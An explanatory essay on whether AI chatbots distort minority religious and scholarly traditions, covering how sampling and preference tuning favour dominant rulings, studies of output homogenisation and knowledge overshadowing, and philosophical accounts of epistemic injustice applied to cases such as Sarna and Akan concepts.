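# AI summaries and the distortion of minority religious and scholarly traditions

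## What an AI summary of a tradition is, and what would count as distortion

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Most people use these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and some ask them what a religion teaches or what a school of thought holds. Traditions differ greatly in how many followers they have and how much has been written about them. Because models learn from written text, they might describe the large traditions well but the small ones badly, or describe the small ones as if they were the large ones. People disagree about whether models do this and whether it wrongs anyone.

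OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion every week. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) gives the breakdown for the year to September: about 45% concern Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Questions about Islam rise around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and questions about Christianity rise around Easter, so many of the people asking presumably observe those occasions. Others may be trying to learn about somebody else's faith, as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes. These outsiders have almost no chance of noticing a wrong answer, whereas believers asking about their own tradition might notice one.

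Religion is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. Users sent about 17.5 billion messages a week in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and the 70 million about religion are 0.4% of that. More than a billion people use the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, so at most about one user in fourteen asks about religion in a given week. But even the 1% of religious requests that concern Buddhism come to some 700,000 a week, and the count leaves out every other company's chatbot. It also leaves out many chatbots that their makers present as spiritual guides or even deities. Millions of people now consult these, according to Zheng et al. (2026), *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*.

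About 22 million of the weekly requests concern religious texts. Another 16 million concern practices and holidays, and about as many concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in The Christian Post, wrote that people want to find relevant commentaries and to understand "how their traditions approach particular questions", and that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". It is hard to help people find commentaries without arbitrating a little. Someone who asks for a good commentary on a verse gets one commentator and not another, and choosing a commentator often means choosing a school.

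### How a model produces a summary

Developers train a language model by collecting a vast quantity of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusting the model until it predicts each next word as well as it can. The result is a very large set of numbers that make some continuations likelier than others, with no separate file on each religion. Suppose nine in ten texts on whether some act breaks a fast report one ruling, and the rest report another. Asked only whether the act breaks the fast, the model will assign roughly nine times the probability to the common ruling. If the software then picks the likeliest words at each step, the rare ruling will hardly ever appear, although a tenth of the texts contain it.

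Naming the smaller school in the question makes the model more likely to give that school's ruling, provided the training text included enough about the school. If it included too little, the model still produces a fluent answer from related material. Text about a tradition is also not always written by its scholars. An opinion piece in Public Square Magazine describes fragments of doctrine blending with pop psychology, Reddit posts and the language of therapy into something plausible but "often subtly wrong for a specific tradition or belief". The piece does not measure how often this happens, but the mechanism it describes follows directly from how training works.

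Developers next train the model on human judgements of which of two answers is better, a step called preference tuning. This makes answers clearer and more useful, but under some conditions it also amplifies whatever most raters already favour. A rater who has never heard of a particular school cannot tell whether an answer states its ruling correctly, so she will favour answers that read well and fit what she has heard elsewhere.

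Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model writes its answer from them. This can correct errors from training if the software finds the right documents. Hani Richter describes how Justin Lester, the pastor of Friendship Baptist Church in Vallejo, California, built a custom version of ChatGPT in 2024 that uses his own sermons to develop material for small groups. With those sermons, the model can rely less on what Christians in general tend to say. An open web search doesn't ensure this, because it may well return popular pages in the language of the question, which could be the same pages that dominated the training text.

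Finally, compression removes nearly everything, because the reader wants a few paragraphs and the tradition may have a thousand years of argument behind it. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". He was talking about morals, but points of doctrine often have no average. If one school permits a food and another forbids it, no position lies halfway between them, so a short answer has to report both or pick one.

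A summary distorts a tradition if it would leave a reader who relied on it with a false belief about what the tradition teaches, or unaware that the tradition exists when it is relevant to the question. Omission alone does not count as distortion, because every summary leaves things out.

### What "minority" can mean

A tradition's number of followers is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. The world has about 500 million Buddhists (University of Groningen, *Is AI a Religion?*) and only some 15 million Jews, yet Judaism draws twice as many requests on ChatGPT as Buddhism.

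The number of followers is also a poor guide to the amount of text. India's 2011 census counted nearly 5 million people who gave their religion as Sarna, the worship at sacred groves that several indigenous peoples of eastern India practise, and about 4.5 million Jains. Jains have a written canon and some two thousand years of commentary, a good deal of it now online, whereas followers of Sarna pass it down largely by word of mouth. A model therefore has far more text about Jainism to learn from. The same mismatch occurs in scholarly traditions. Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic, left an enormous and very technical literature in Sanskrit, most of which nobody has translated into English.

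A tradition can also be a small branch of a large religion, and a summary of that religion may then overlook it even if plenty has been written about it. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has roughly 17 million members, more than there are Jews in the world, and publishes a great deal about itself. It regards itself as Christian, but many other Christians disagree. Public Square Magazine recounts that when the US military revised its "faith codes", it decided not to officially designate the church "Christian", and Senator Mike Lee of Utah was among those who protested. A model asked what Christians believe about the Trinity may have ample material on the Latter-day Saint view, which differs from that of most churches. But the question doesn't mention Latter-day Saints, and most of the text that fits it comes from some two billion other Christians.

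These cases call for different remedies. More digitised text would help with Sarna and Navya-Nyaya. It would do much less for the Latter-day Saints, because their problem is what a model does when nobody names them. So "minority" is best taken as a relative term. A minority tradition has far fewer followers, or far less written about it, than some related tradition, and anyone who uses the word should say which related tradition they mean.

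Some traditions are small enough to drop out of the statistics. The five religions in OpenAI's breakdown account for 86% of requests. The other 14%, nearly ten million a week, covers every other faith as well as questions about religion in general. Writing for a news site that serves modern Pagans, Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, reasonably asked how the company recognises and counts requests about Pagan and Witchcraft practice. OpenAI's general usage statistics, published as *Signals individual data* (2026), are based on a sample of messages from personal accounts. To turn such a sample into a count by religion, a person or a program has to decide which religion each message is about, and a request about a solstice rite could easily be classified as folklore.

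### Four kinds of error, and how to tell them apart

Suppose four schools, A, B, C and D, give four different rulings on each of 100 questions. (The Islamic schools of law disagree on many points, though seldom this neatly.) A is the largest school and D the smallest. A tester asks a model every question four times, naming a different school each time, and finds that it gets 40 of D's rulings wrong, an accuracy of 60%. At least three quite different situations could produce that figure.

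| Pattern | Errors about D | Of these, A's ruling | B's ruling | C's ruling | Errors about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 40 |
| Unequal error | 40 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Directional error | 40 | 34 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

Under noise, the wrong answers about D spread evenly over the other three schools, and the model is equally inaccurate about all four, so it is unreliable but not biased towards any school. Under unequal error, the wrong answers about D still spread evenly, but the model makes only 15 mistakes about A. Followers of D get less accurate answers than followers of A, but the errors don't steer them towards A's doctrine in particular. Under directional error, 34 of the 40 wrong answers give A's ruling under D's name. A follower of D who trusted the model would unknowingly follow A's ruling on about a third of these questions.

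An accuracy score for D cannot separate these patterns, because it is 60% in every row. Separate scores for each school distinguish noise from the other two patterns, because under noise A also has 40 errors. But the scores for A and D are identical under unequal and directional error. Only the middle columns distinguish those two, and to fill them in the tester has to record which wrong answer the model gave. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, often reports a single score for all its questions together, which hides even the gap between A and D.

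The table of replacements can also mislead if A and D have similar doctrines. A model might then confuse them in both directions, and many of the errors about D would give A's ruling for reasons unrelated to A's size. The errors about A help to test this. If 12 of the 15 errors about A give D's ruling, the model is confusing the two. If only four or five do, while 34 of the 40 errors about D give A's ruling, A's dominance is a better explanation than similarity.

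Small numbers can also mislead. With 40 errors and no favouritism, about 13 would give A's ruling, and 34 is far more than chance would produce. But if a test finds only nine errors about D and five of them give A's ruling, the apparent tilt could be chance, which would produce a result at least as lopsided about one time in seven.

A reader who asks several chatbots and takes the majority answer can rely on their agreement only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each model independently has a 60% chance of getting any given ruling right, a majority of five models will be right on about 68 questions in 100, and a majority of 25 on about 85. The majority's accuracy keeps rising as more models are added. But if all the models learned from much the same text and wrongly give A's ruling on the same 34 questions, asking 25 of them will produce the same 34 errors as asking one,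 and those errors will look like a consensus.

The table does not show omissions. Suppose the tester asks the 100 questions again without naming a school, and on 80 of them the model gives only A's ruling. Each of these default answers reports A accurately, so a scorer looking for false statements would find none, even though all 80 omit D.

Calling an omission a fault requires a standard for what should have been included. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes one attempt to set such a standard, by researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. They surveyed 1,125 American adults in May 2026 and collected 11,250 ratings of whether people expected religion to come up in answers to ethical and personal questions. This defines omission as leaving religion out where readers would expect it. But the standard works better for religion in general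 than for small religions, because most American adults would not miss a tradition they have never heard of, and a model could meet their expectations without ever mentioning it.

### Four positions

Views on these errors fall roughly into four camps. One holds that models replace minority accounts with dominant ones, so the mistakes are mostly directional errors and omissions. Fortune's article reports an anthropologist's related worry that using religion to teach AI right from wrong can prioritise some traditions and distort others. A second camp holds that the replacement is an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, whether or not it harms them in other ways. Sceptics reply that the errors are noise, or artefacts of how researchers build and score their tests. A fourth camp holds that models only repeat a flattening that encyclopaedias and textbooks carried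 out long ago.

These four positions address more than one question. The first camp and the sceptics disagree about what the table of replacements would show, and better testing could settle that. The charge of injustice depends on the replacement being real and adds a moral claim that no benchmark can test. The view that models repeat older reference works is compatible with 34 out of 40 errors favouring the largest school, but it denies that the problem started with the models.

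## The case that models replace minority accounts with dominant ones

A model could replace a small tradition's account with a larger one's even if no one involved is prejudiced. In the strongest version of this argument, each ordinary step in making a chatbot fluent and helpful favours whatever is already common and builds on the imbalance left by earlier steps.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

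Scholars of a religion might disagree on ten points, with 70% of the relevant text on each point taking the dominant view. A reader who picked one text at random for each point would find the dominant view about seven times, and would have only about a 3% chance of finding it all ten times. A model that always gives the most likely answer would report the dominant view all ten times, omitting views that make up 30% of the text.

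Most chatbots add some randomness, which reduces this effect a little. They draw each word from a weighted list, and developers usually adjust the weights to favour the more likely words. One setting, the temperature, does this smoothly. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to one. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely words altogether. At 0.9, it keeps only the most likely words that together account for 90% of the probability. If three rulings have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a single word separates them, the third ruling can never appear at that setting.

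The arithmetic holds, but real text may not fit the example, which assumes that each text takes one side. Plenty of religious writing reports disagreements, and then the most likely answer may well be that scholars differ, followed by both views. The argument is therefore most convincing for short questions that call for a single ruling. It is also convincing for disputes that majority writers never mention because they don't think of them as disputes.

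### What preference tuning adds

Preference tuning could make the imbalance worse if raters like familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then measured how probable each answer was under two base models, which are trained only to predict text. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. An answer that was one standard deviation more probable had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Across four preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias.

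A modest bias of this kind can have a large effect, because of how tuning uses the ratings. Write p(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward raters give is the answer's real quality plus a bonus for typicality:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

Here α measures how much raters favour typical text. Tuning pushes the model towards high rewards but penalises it for drifting away from the base model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a known form, in which the tuned probability is proportional to p(y) × exp(reward(y)/β). Substituting the reward turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of p(y):

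tuned(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels, leaving each answer's original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than one whenever raters have any preference for typical answers. For three views that start with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the effect is as follows.

| Power | Dominant view | Second view | Third view |
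|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| 2 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | under 1% |

At a power of 2, the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. They add to 0.54, and dividing each by 0.54 gives the shares in the table. The third view falls from one answer in ten to one in 54. A model tuned this way would give the dominant view on about nine of the ten disputed points even if it sampled its answers at random from the tuned probabilities.

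The cancellation requires the competing answers to be tied on quality. This assumption is reasonable when the question names no school, since each ruling is correct for somebody. It is also reasonable in a worse case, where the question names a small school but the raters don't know its rulings. If raters did recognise the right ruling, their preference for it could outweigh the bonus for typicality.

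The size of the power is much less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with their two base models, but they used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The implied power therefore falls as answers get longer. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the lower estimate gives a power of about 6.7 for a one-token answer and about 1.03 for a 200-token answer. The measured bias could therefore nearly eliminate a minority ruling from one-word answers while barely affecting a page-long explanation.

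Wording also complicates the result, because the formula applies to particular strings of words and a doctrine can be phrased in many ways. Suppose the dominant view's 70% is split equally among seven phrasings, at 10% each, while the second view's 20% belongs to one fixed wording, such as a creed. Squaring gives the dominant view a total of 0.07 (seven times 0.01) and the second view 0.04. The dominant view's lead shrinks from 3.5:1 to 1.75:1, and the most likely single string is the minority's creed.

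Models' output becomes less varied during training, though preference tuning seems to be only part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, a family of open models, at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference tuning, so more than two thirds of the loss came before preference tuning. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers chat software wraps around each message also reduce diversity, even at high temperature. Training on examples does not always reduce it, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate.

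Questions with many correct answers, such as a request to name a US state, are a closer comparison to doctrine than poems are. When asked directly, models kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a set of answers with their probabilities, one model's probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text. The model had learned about the less popular states but didn't name them when asked directly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers works about as well. Nobody in these experiments asked about rulings, but if the same pattern holds for them, a model could leave a minority view out of its usual answers even though it can state that view well.

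### English sources and popular pages

The language of the sources is one likely origin of the 70% in the example. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 kinds of question about 155 topics to 27 models and broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. For topics tied to eight countries, they compared the claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more for five of the countries, and the local-language version significantly more for none.

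Some of this is unsurprising because the questions were in English. The topics were public figures and historical events with reasonably developed English articles, which excludes most small religious traditions. English sources also may not always favour a country's dominant tradition. A sect that foreign scholars have studied closely might get a fuller account in English than in the language of its neighbours. The finding shows whose description of a country the models tend to repeat, but it doesn't by itself show that this description leaves out the country's minorities.

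Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, came closer to tracing answers to their sources. They asked OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, about the food and clothing of 110 cultures, and searched that text for the origin of its answers. For cultures that appeared often in the text, the model produced more items it had memorised as theirs, and for some rare cultures it produced none. It also produced extremely common items whichever culture the question named, which is the kind of replacement the argument describes. However, the study tested only one fairly small model, and errors about food are easier to identify than errors about doctrine.

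Retrieval undoes some of this. Wright and colleagues found that letting the models consult search results raised the diversity of their claims from about 940 to about 1,600, measured as the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. But topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China benefited more than the others. The gain for each country was closely related to the diversity of its search results (a correlation of 0.73), and the researchers had searched from the US region. *MSQA* (2026), which tests models on questions written natively in many languages, also found that web retrieval gave limited and uneven gains.

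The argument also depends on whether the popular pages a search favours usually give the dominant account. They plausibly do, since few links point to a small seminary's website. But these studies measured differences between countries and languages and didn't check whether the top results on a disputed ruling came from the largest school, so this step remains an inference.

A broader version of the argument covers styles of thinking as well as facts. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review evidence that models narrow language, perspective and reasoning. They cite work showing that after models polished Reddit posts, news articles and essays, the writing revealed less about its authors' politics, age or personality. They also cite researchers who gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times.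 Its answers varied much less than people's did, and were closer to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Sourati and colleagues attribute the narrowing to training that favours frequent patterns and smooths over rare ones, and newer models are trained this way too.

Sourati and colleagues' argument about reasoning matters most for scholarly traditions, because a school of thought is partly a way of arguing. They note that Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, whereas European-American children tend to use taxonomic categories. They worry that models trained to reason in explicit, linear steps will make other styles rarer. They also describe a feedback loop in which people absorb models' phrasing and ideas and repeat them in writing that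 is then used to train later models. A minority account that made up 20% of the training text in one round could make up a smaller share in the next.

Their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that some standardisation helps people coordinate and communicate. The studies they cite mostly concern style, values and creative work. None of that is direct evidence that a model will misstate what a particular school teaches.

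### Different models, similar answers

If models learn from similar text and go through similar tuning, different models should give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* on more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100, and drew 50 responses to each from every model. To compare responses, they converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored every pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum.

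Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river. Two Alibaba models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and found that the automatic scorers used in training match human opinion less closely when people consider two answers about equally good. A scorer may still score one answer higher, and training would then favour that answer for no good reason.

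The similarity scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Two responses to the same request share a topic, length and register, and typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for this baseline.

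The river metaphor also survives, and it appeared in 90% of the original responses. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a matching set of human metaphors. The models faithfully reproduced a human habit if 90% of people would also have written about a river, but amplified it if only 40% would have. The argument about minority traditions depends on amplification, which this study can't establish without the human figure. Similarity scores are also a weak measure for doctrine, because "the act breaks the fast" and "the act does not break the fast" would score as very similar.

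Shared factual errors are better evidence. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems and found 172 that all four got wrong. In 137 of these, the models said a script had a feature it lacks, and 75 of the errors were false claims that a script is used for religion. Models that all get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, but random guessing would not produce about four times as many wrong "yes" answers as wrong "no" answers. The models may have filled gaps in their knowledge with what is true of famous scripts, though the count alone doesn't prove it.

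*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared what Gemini, GPT and Claude models present as important in nine countries' cultures with what people there consider important. The three sets of errors correlated at about 0.97. Part of that correlation is probably arithmetic, because each error is a model's estimate minus the same human figure. Models that gave nearly flat estimates would have strongly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Either way, checking one chatbot's answer against another's would not have exposed the errors.

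### Naming the tradition

Favoring the likeliest answer skews summaries toward the dominant view only if that view is the likeliest answer to the question the user asked. If someone asks what Latter-day Saints, rather than Christians in general, believe about the Trinity, different texts are relevant, and most texts that discuss the Latter-day Saint view presumably report it correctly.

In that case the same sharpening helps the minority when most texts describe it accurately. If 90% of the texts that name a small school state its ruling correctly and 10% confuse it with a larger school's, squaring the shares makes the correct ruling about 99% likely. But outsiders may have written most of the texts about a school. If 60% of the texts that name it repeat an opponent's version of its teaching, naming the school doesn't help, because squaring raises that version to 69%.

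Some evidence supports the hopeful prediction. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared questions that stated a cultural context with questions in the local language that left it implicit. Models did better when the context was stated, but adding even a culturally relevant word to the implicit questions sharply reduced the gap. So the models had much of the local knowledge and needed a cue to produce it. However, explicit cues also made the answers more stereotypical. Sourati and colleagues describe the same problem when a prompt tells a model to speak as a member of some group, since the result is often an outsider's caricature. A follower of a small tradition who names it in a prompt might therefore get an answer that is about the right tradition but unlike anything an insider would write.

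Other evidence suggests that a model can overlook a name in a question entirely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied raters' preferences, showed in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that when a question contains several conditions, a common one can make a model overlook a rare one, even if every statement in the training text is true. In an example from their follow-up, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

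Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on artificial statements in which one pattern was between two and 100 times as common as another. The rate at which models gave the common answer to the rare question rose in proportion to the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 5 to 1 up to 10 to 1 raised it as much as going from 50 to 1 up to 100 to 1. The rate also rose when the words that marked the rare case were a smaller part of the question. Both conditions apply to a long question about fasting in which the only distinguishing word is "Ibadi", the name of a school of Islam found mainly in Oman. The law comes from strings of random tokens and from fine-tuning on invented facts, so its exact slope may not carry over to religious text. But it gives a reason to expect errors that favour the dominant account even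 when the user names the school. If the school's own texts were clear, a model's tendency to choose the likeliest answer would not by itself predict those errors.

Models don't always default to the culture with the most texts. *CulTrace* (2025) examined the internal layers of small models as they answered questions about various cultures, to see which culture they wrongly associated with each question. Gemma-4b defaulted to the United States, as the number of texts would suggest, but Llama-8b defaulted to Japan.

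## The case that the replacement is an epistemic injustice

A model that replaces a small tradition's account with a larger one's gives wrong or incomplete answers, but an error isn't always an injustice. If a street map misplaces a village, the villagers have no grievance unless the mistake arose or persists unfairly. McGlynn makes the same distinction in *Epistemic Injustice*, where he says that injustice involves treatment or outcomes that are unfair and undeserved as well as harmful. People who call the replacement an epistemic injustice therefore have to show what is unfair about it.

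### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Most arguments for this view start from the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book on the subject, Fricker (2007) describes the wrong done to a speaker who gets less credibility than she deserves because the hearer is prejudiced, as when a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because of his race. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that such cases involve identity power, the ability to control other people's actions in a way that depends on shared ideas about social identities.

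Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, can occur even if every hearer is well disposed. It happens when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or can't explain it to others, because society has largely shut their group out of shaping its common concepts. In her best-known example, women who were sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed struggled to say what was wrong with what had happened to them.

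These ideas apply to Sarna, the grove worship of eastern India. In spring, when the sal trees flower, a village priest makes offerings at the grove. Suppose that for the villagers the religion consists mainly in doing this properly, and that an official describes it as a belief in nature spirits. The description might be true, but it would still leave a reader thinking of Sarna as a set of opinions that someone could hold without ever visiting a grove.

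If the official ignores the priest's correction because he assumes that villagers don't understand religion, the priest suffers testimonial injustice. Hermeneutical injustice fits less well, because the villagers understand their own practice and have words for it in their own languages. But they may lack a way to explain it to people who think of religion in terms of creeds, founders and scriptures. India's 2011 census form didn't help them do this, since it gave numbered codes to six religions and left everyone else to write in a name.

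### When a group has the concepts and others won't use them

Gaile Pohlhaus's idea of wilful hermeneutical ignorance suits this situation better. It describes cases where a marginalised group has developed concepts for its own experience, but more powerful people keep misunderstanding that experience because they refuse to learn those concepts. Kristie Dotson's contributory injustice describes what the group loses as a result. Its members try to add something to common knowledge, but hearers insist on interpreting it with concepts that don't fit, so it never becomes part of that knowledge.

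The official is wilfully ignorant if followers have told him that the offering is central and he still files everything under "beliefs" because his form has a box for beliefs. The followers suffer contributory injustice when he reports their careful explanation as a quaint idea about trees. Both charges require that better concepts were available and that somebody declined to use them, so a gap in the public vocabulary is not enough.

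Sometimes the hearer doesn't notice that anything is missing. Dominik (2025) describes a form of misinterpretation in which the dominant group shares a concept with the minority but gives it different content and connotations. The word "priest" could easily be misread this way. A reader who knows only Catholic priests may assume that a Sarna priest was ordained by some kind of bishop and preaches sermons. She would find nothing in the sentence "a priest makes offerings" to correct that assumption.

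### What writers on AI have added

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) adapts Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice into four for programs that generate text and images.

| Kind | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats and spreads prejudices from its training data | ChatGPT wrote propaganda denying abuses against Uyghurs when a tester asked for it |
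| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group | Users of the forum 4chan shared ways to make racist images with Bing Image Creator |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the concepts to interpret an experience and misrepresents it | Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get unequal information because of who they are or what language they use | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike in Turkish than in Kurdish |

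A chatbot that reduced Sarna to beliefs would show hermeneutical ignorance. One that gave only the largest school's ruling would come closer to amplified testimonial injustice, a term Kay and colleagues also use for the tendency to reproduce voices that are common online and erase marginalised ones. Their main evidence for it, however, comes from tests that asked for falsehoods. The company NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write 100 false narratives in January 2023 and it wrote 80, and two months later GPT-4 wrote all 100. Someone who asks what a school teaches wants the truth, so the smiles are a closer parallel, since nobody seems to have asked for them.

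A related problem is language modelling bias, which *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) defines as uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions. The paper attributes this bias both to the technology and to research methods that disregard what language communities need. Hungarian, for instance, has everyday words for "elder brother" and "younger brother" but no common word for "brother". A translation program turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence about an elder brother who is three years younger.

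*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports the argument that this bias is an epistemic injustice, because AI systems handle dominant groups' languages precisely but are much worse at expressing concepts that matter to marginalised communities. If the name of a religious rite has no English equivalent, a model trained mostly on English may use the nearest English word, which is often a Christian one.

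### Erasure, and what it would take to show it

In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) thinks these categories leave out the most serious possibility. People who rely on models for explanations might gradually stop using their own concepts, because models rarely use statistically marginal ones. He calls this generative hermeneutical erasure.

Mollema's example comes from the Akan people of West Africa. In Akan thought, *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* activates a person, *mogya* (blood) accounts for people's social nature, and *ntoro* accounts for what a father passes on spiritually. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions that these concepts answer, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers mentioned the concepts. He accepts that models can define the words, but says this is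 irrelevant because models don't use them to explain anything unless someone asks.

Mollema considers the objection that dominant and marginalised groups share much of their thinking. For example, everybody fills the tank when the fuel gauge shows "E". He replies that shared ideas are common in the training text and will survive anyway, so the smaller group loses what is distinctive about it. This is a good reply, and it fits the fact that choosing the most likely answer favours common ideas over rare ones.

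The example itself is weaker. Mollema says that ChatGPT shouldn't give Akan answers by default, and it is hard to see what else he wanted it to do. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) requires more than this before an omission counts as erasure. An analyst must say who or what is being erased, in which output, and what knowledge that output should reflect. She must then describe an alternative output that gives the target more emphasis, name the unjust conditions that the actual output reproduces, and show that the alternative would reproduce them less.

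Mollema cites the Akan concepts, ChatGPT's answers, and a history of colonial powers imposing their own ways of thinking, but he doesn't describe a better answer. An answer about fatherhood that covered the views of every people on earth would be useless. But if a user in Ghana asked in Twi, an Akan language, what a father passes on to his child's spirit, and got a page of Western psychology, the better answer would be obvious. Developers couldn't excuse the omission just by saying that the training text was in English, since Liu and colleagues point out that users may expect a general-purpose system to draw on knowledge written in other languages.

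Mollema's larger claim, that people will lose their concepts, is a prediction about years of use. Four questions on one day can't test it.

### Measuring the shortfall

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on these injustices. They compare an ideal condition, I*, with the actual condition, I:

Δ = |I* − I|

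For testimonial injustice, I* is the speaker's reliability and I is the credibility hearers give her. If a priest is right about his own rites 95% of the time and readers treat him as right 60% of the time, the shortfall is 0.35. For contributory injustice, the shortfall is the part of a marginalised group's concepts that others never take up. Quaresmini and colleagues then summarise how unevenly a good such as credibility is spread, using indices that economists developed for inequality in income and wealth.

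Accuracy about a tradition could be treated as the good being distributed. Suppose a model gets 85% of school A's rulings right, 70% of B's, 65% of C's and 60% of D's. The Hoover index is the share of the total that would have to move from those above the average to those below it to make everyone equal. The total is 280 points and the average is 70. Only A is above the average, by 15 points, so the index is 15/280, or about 5%. If the model were 60% accurate about all four schools, the index would be zero, although the model would get 40% of each school's rulings wrong.

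Neither the index nor the accuracy scores behind it can show whether one tradition is replacing another. The shortfall formula also uses an absolute value, so a chatbot that readers wrongly trust over a priest gets the same score as a source they trust too little by the same amount.

Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture the whole wrong. On their account, shortfalls are an injustice only when they are systematic and structured by identity prejudice. The formula includes neither condition, so both need separate evidence.

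### Why anti-discrimination law is a poor fit

Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that discrimination law is not well suited to complaints that models treat minority traditions unjustly. They think generative AI makes the majority's way of knowing the default and everyone else's a deviation from it. They add that nobody can practically trace a model's outputs to particular sources, and that later tuning changes those outputs but not the knowledge underlying them.

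Courts usually identify discrimination by comparing a practice with a neutral baseline. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one, which kept out many black workers. The court didn't have to find that the employer meant to discriminate, but it had a specific requirement to strike down. Abiri and Towfigh say a language model has no such requirement, because its outputs come from the whole system, which one company may train, another fine-tune and a third deploy. There is also no neutral baseline to compare the model with, since its skewed default serves as the baseline. And much of the harm lies in how a model represents people, whereas discrimination law deals mainly with things like jobs and loans.

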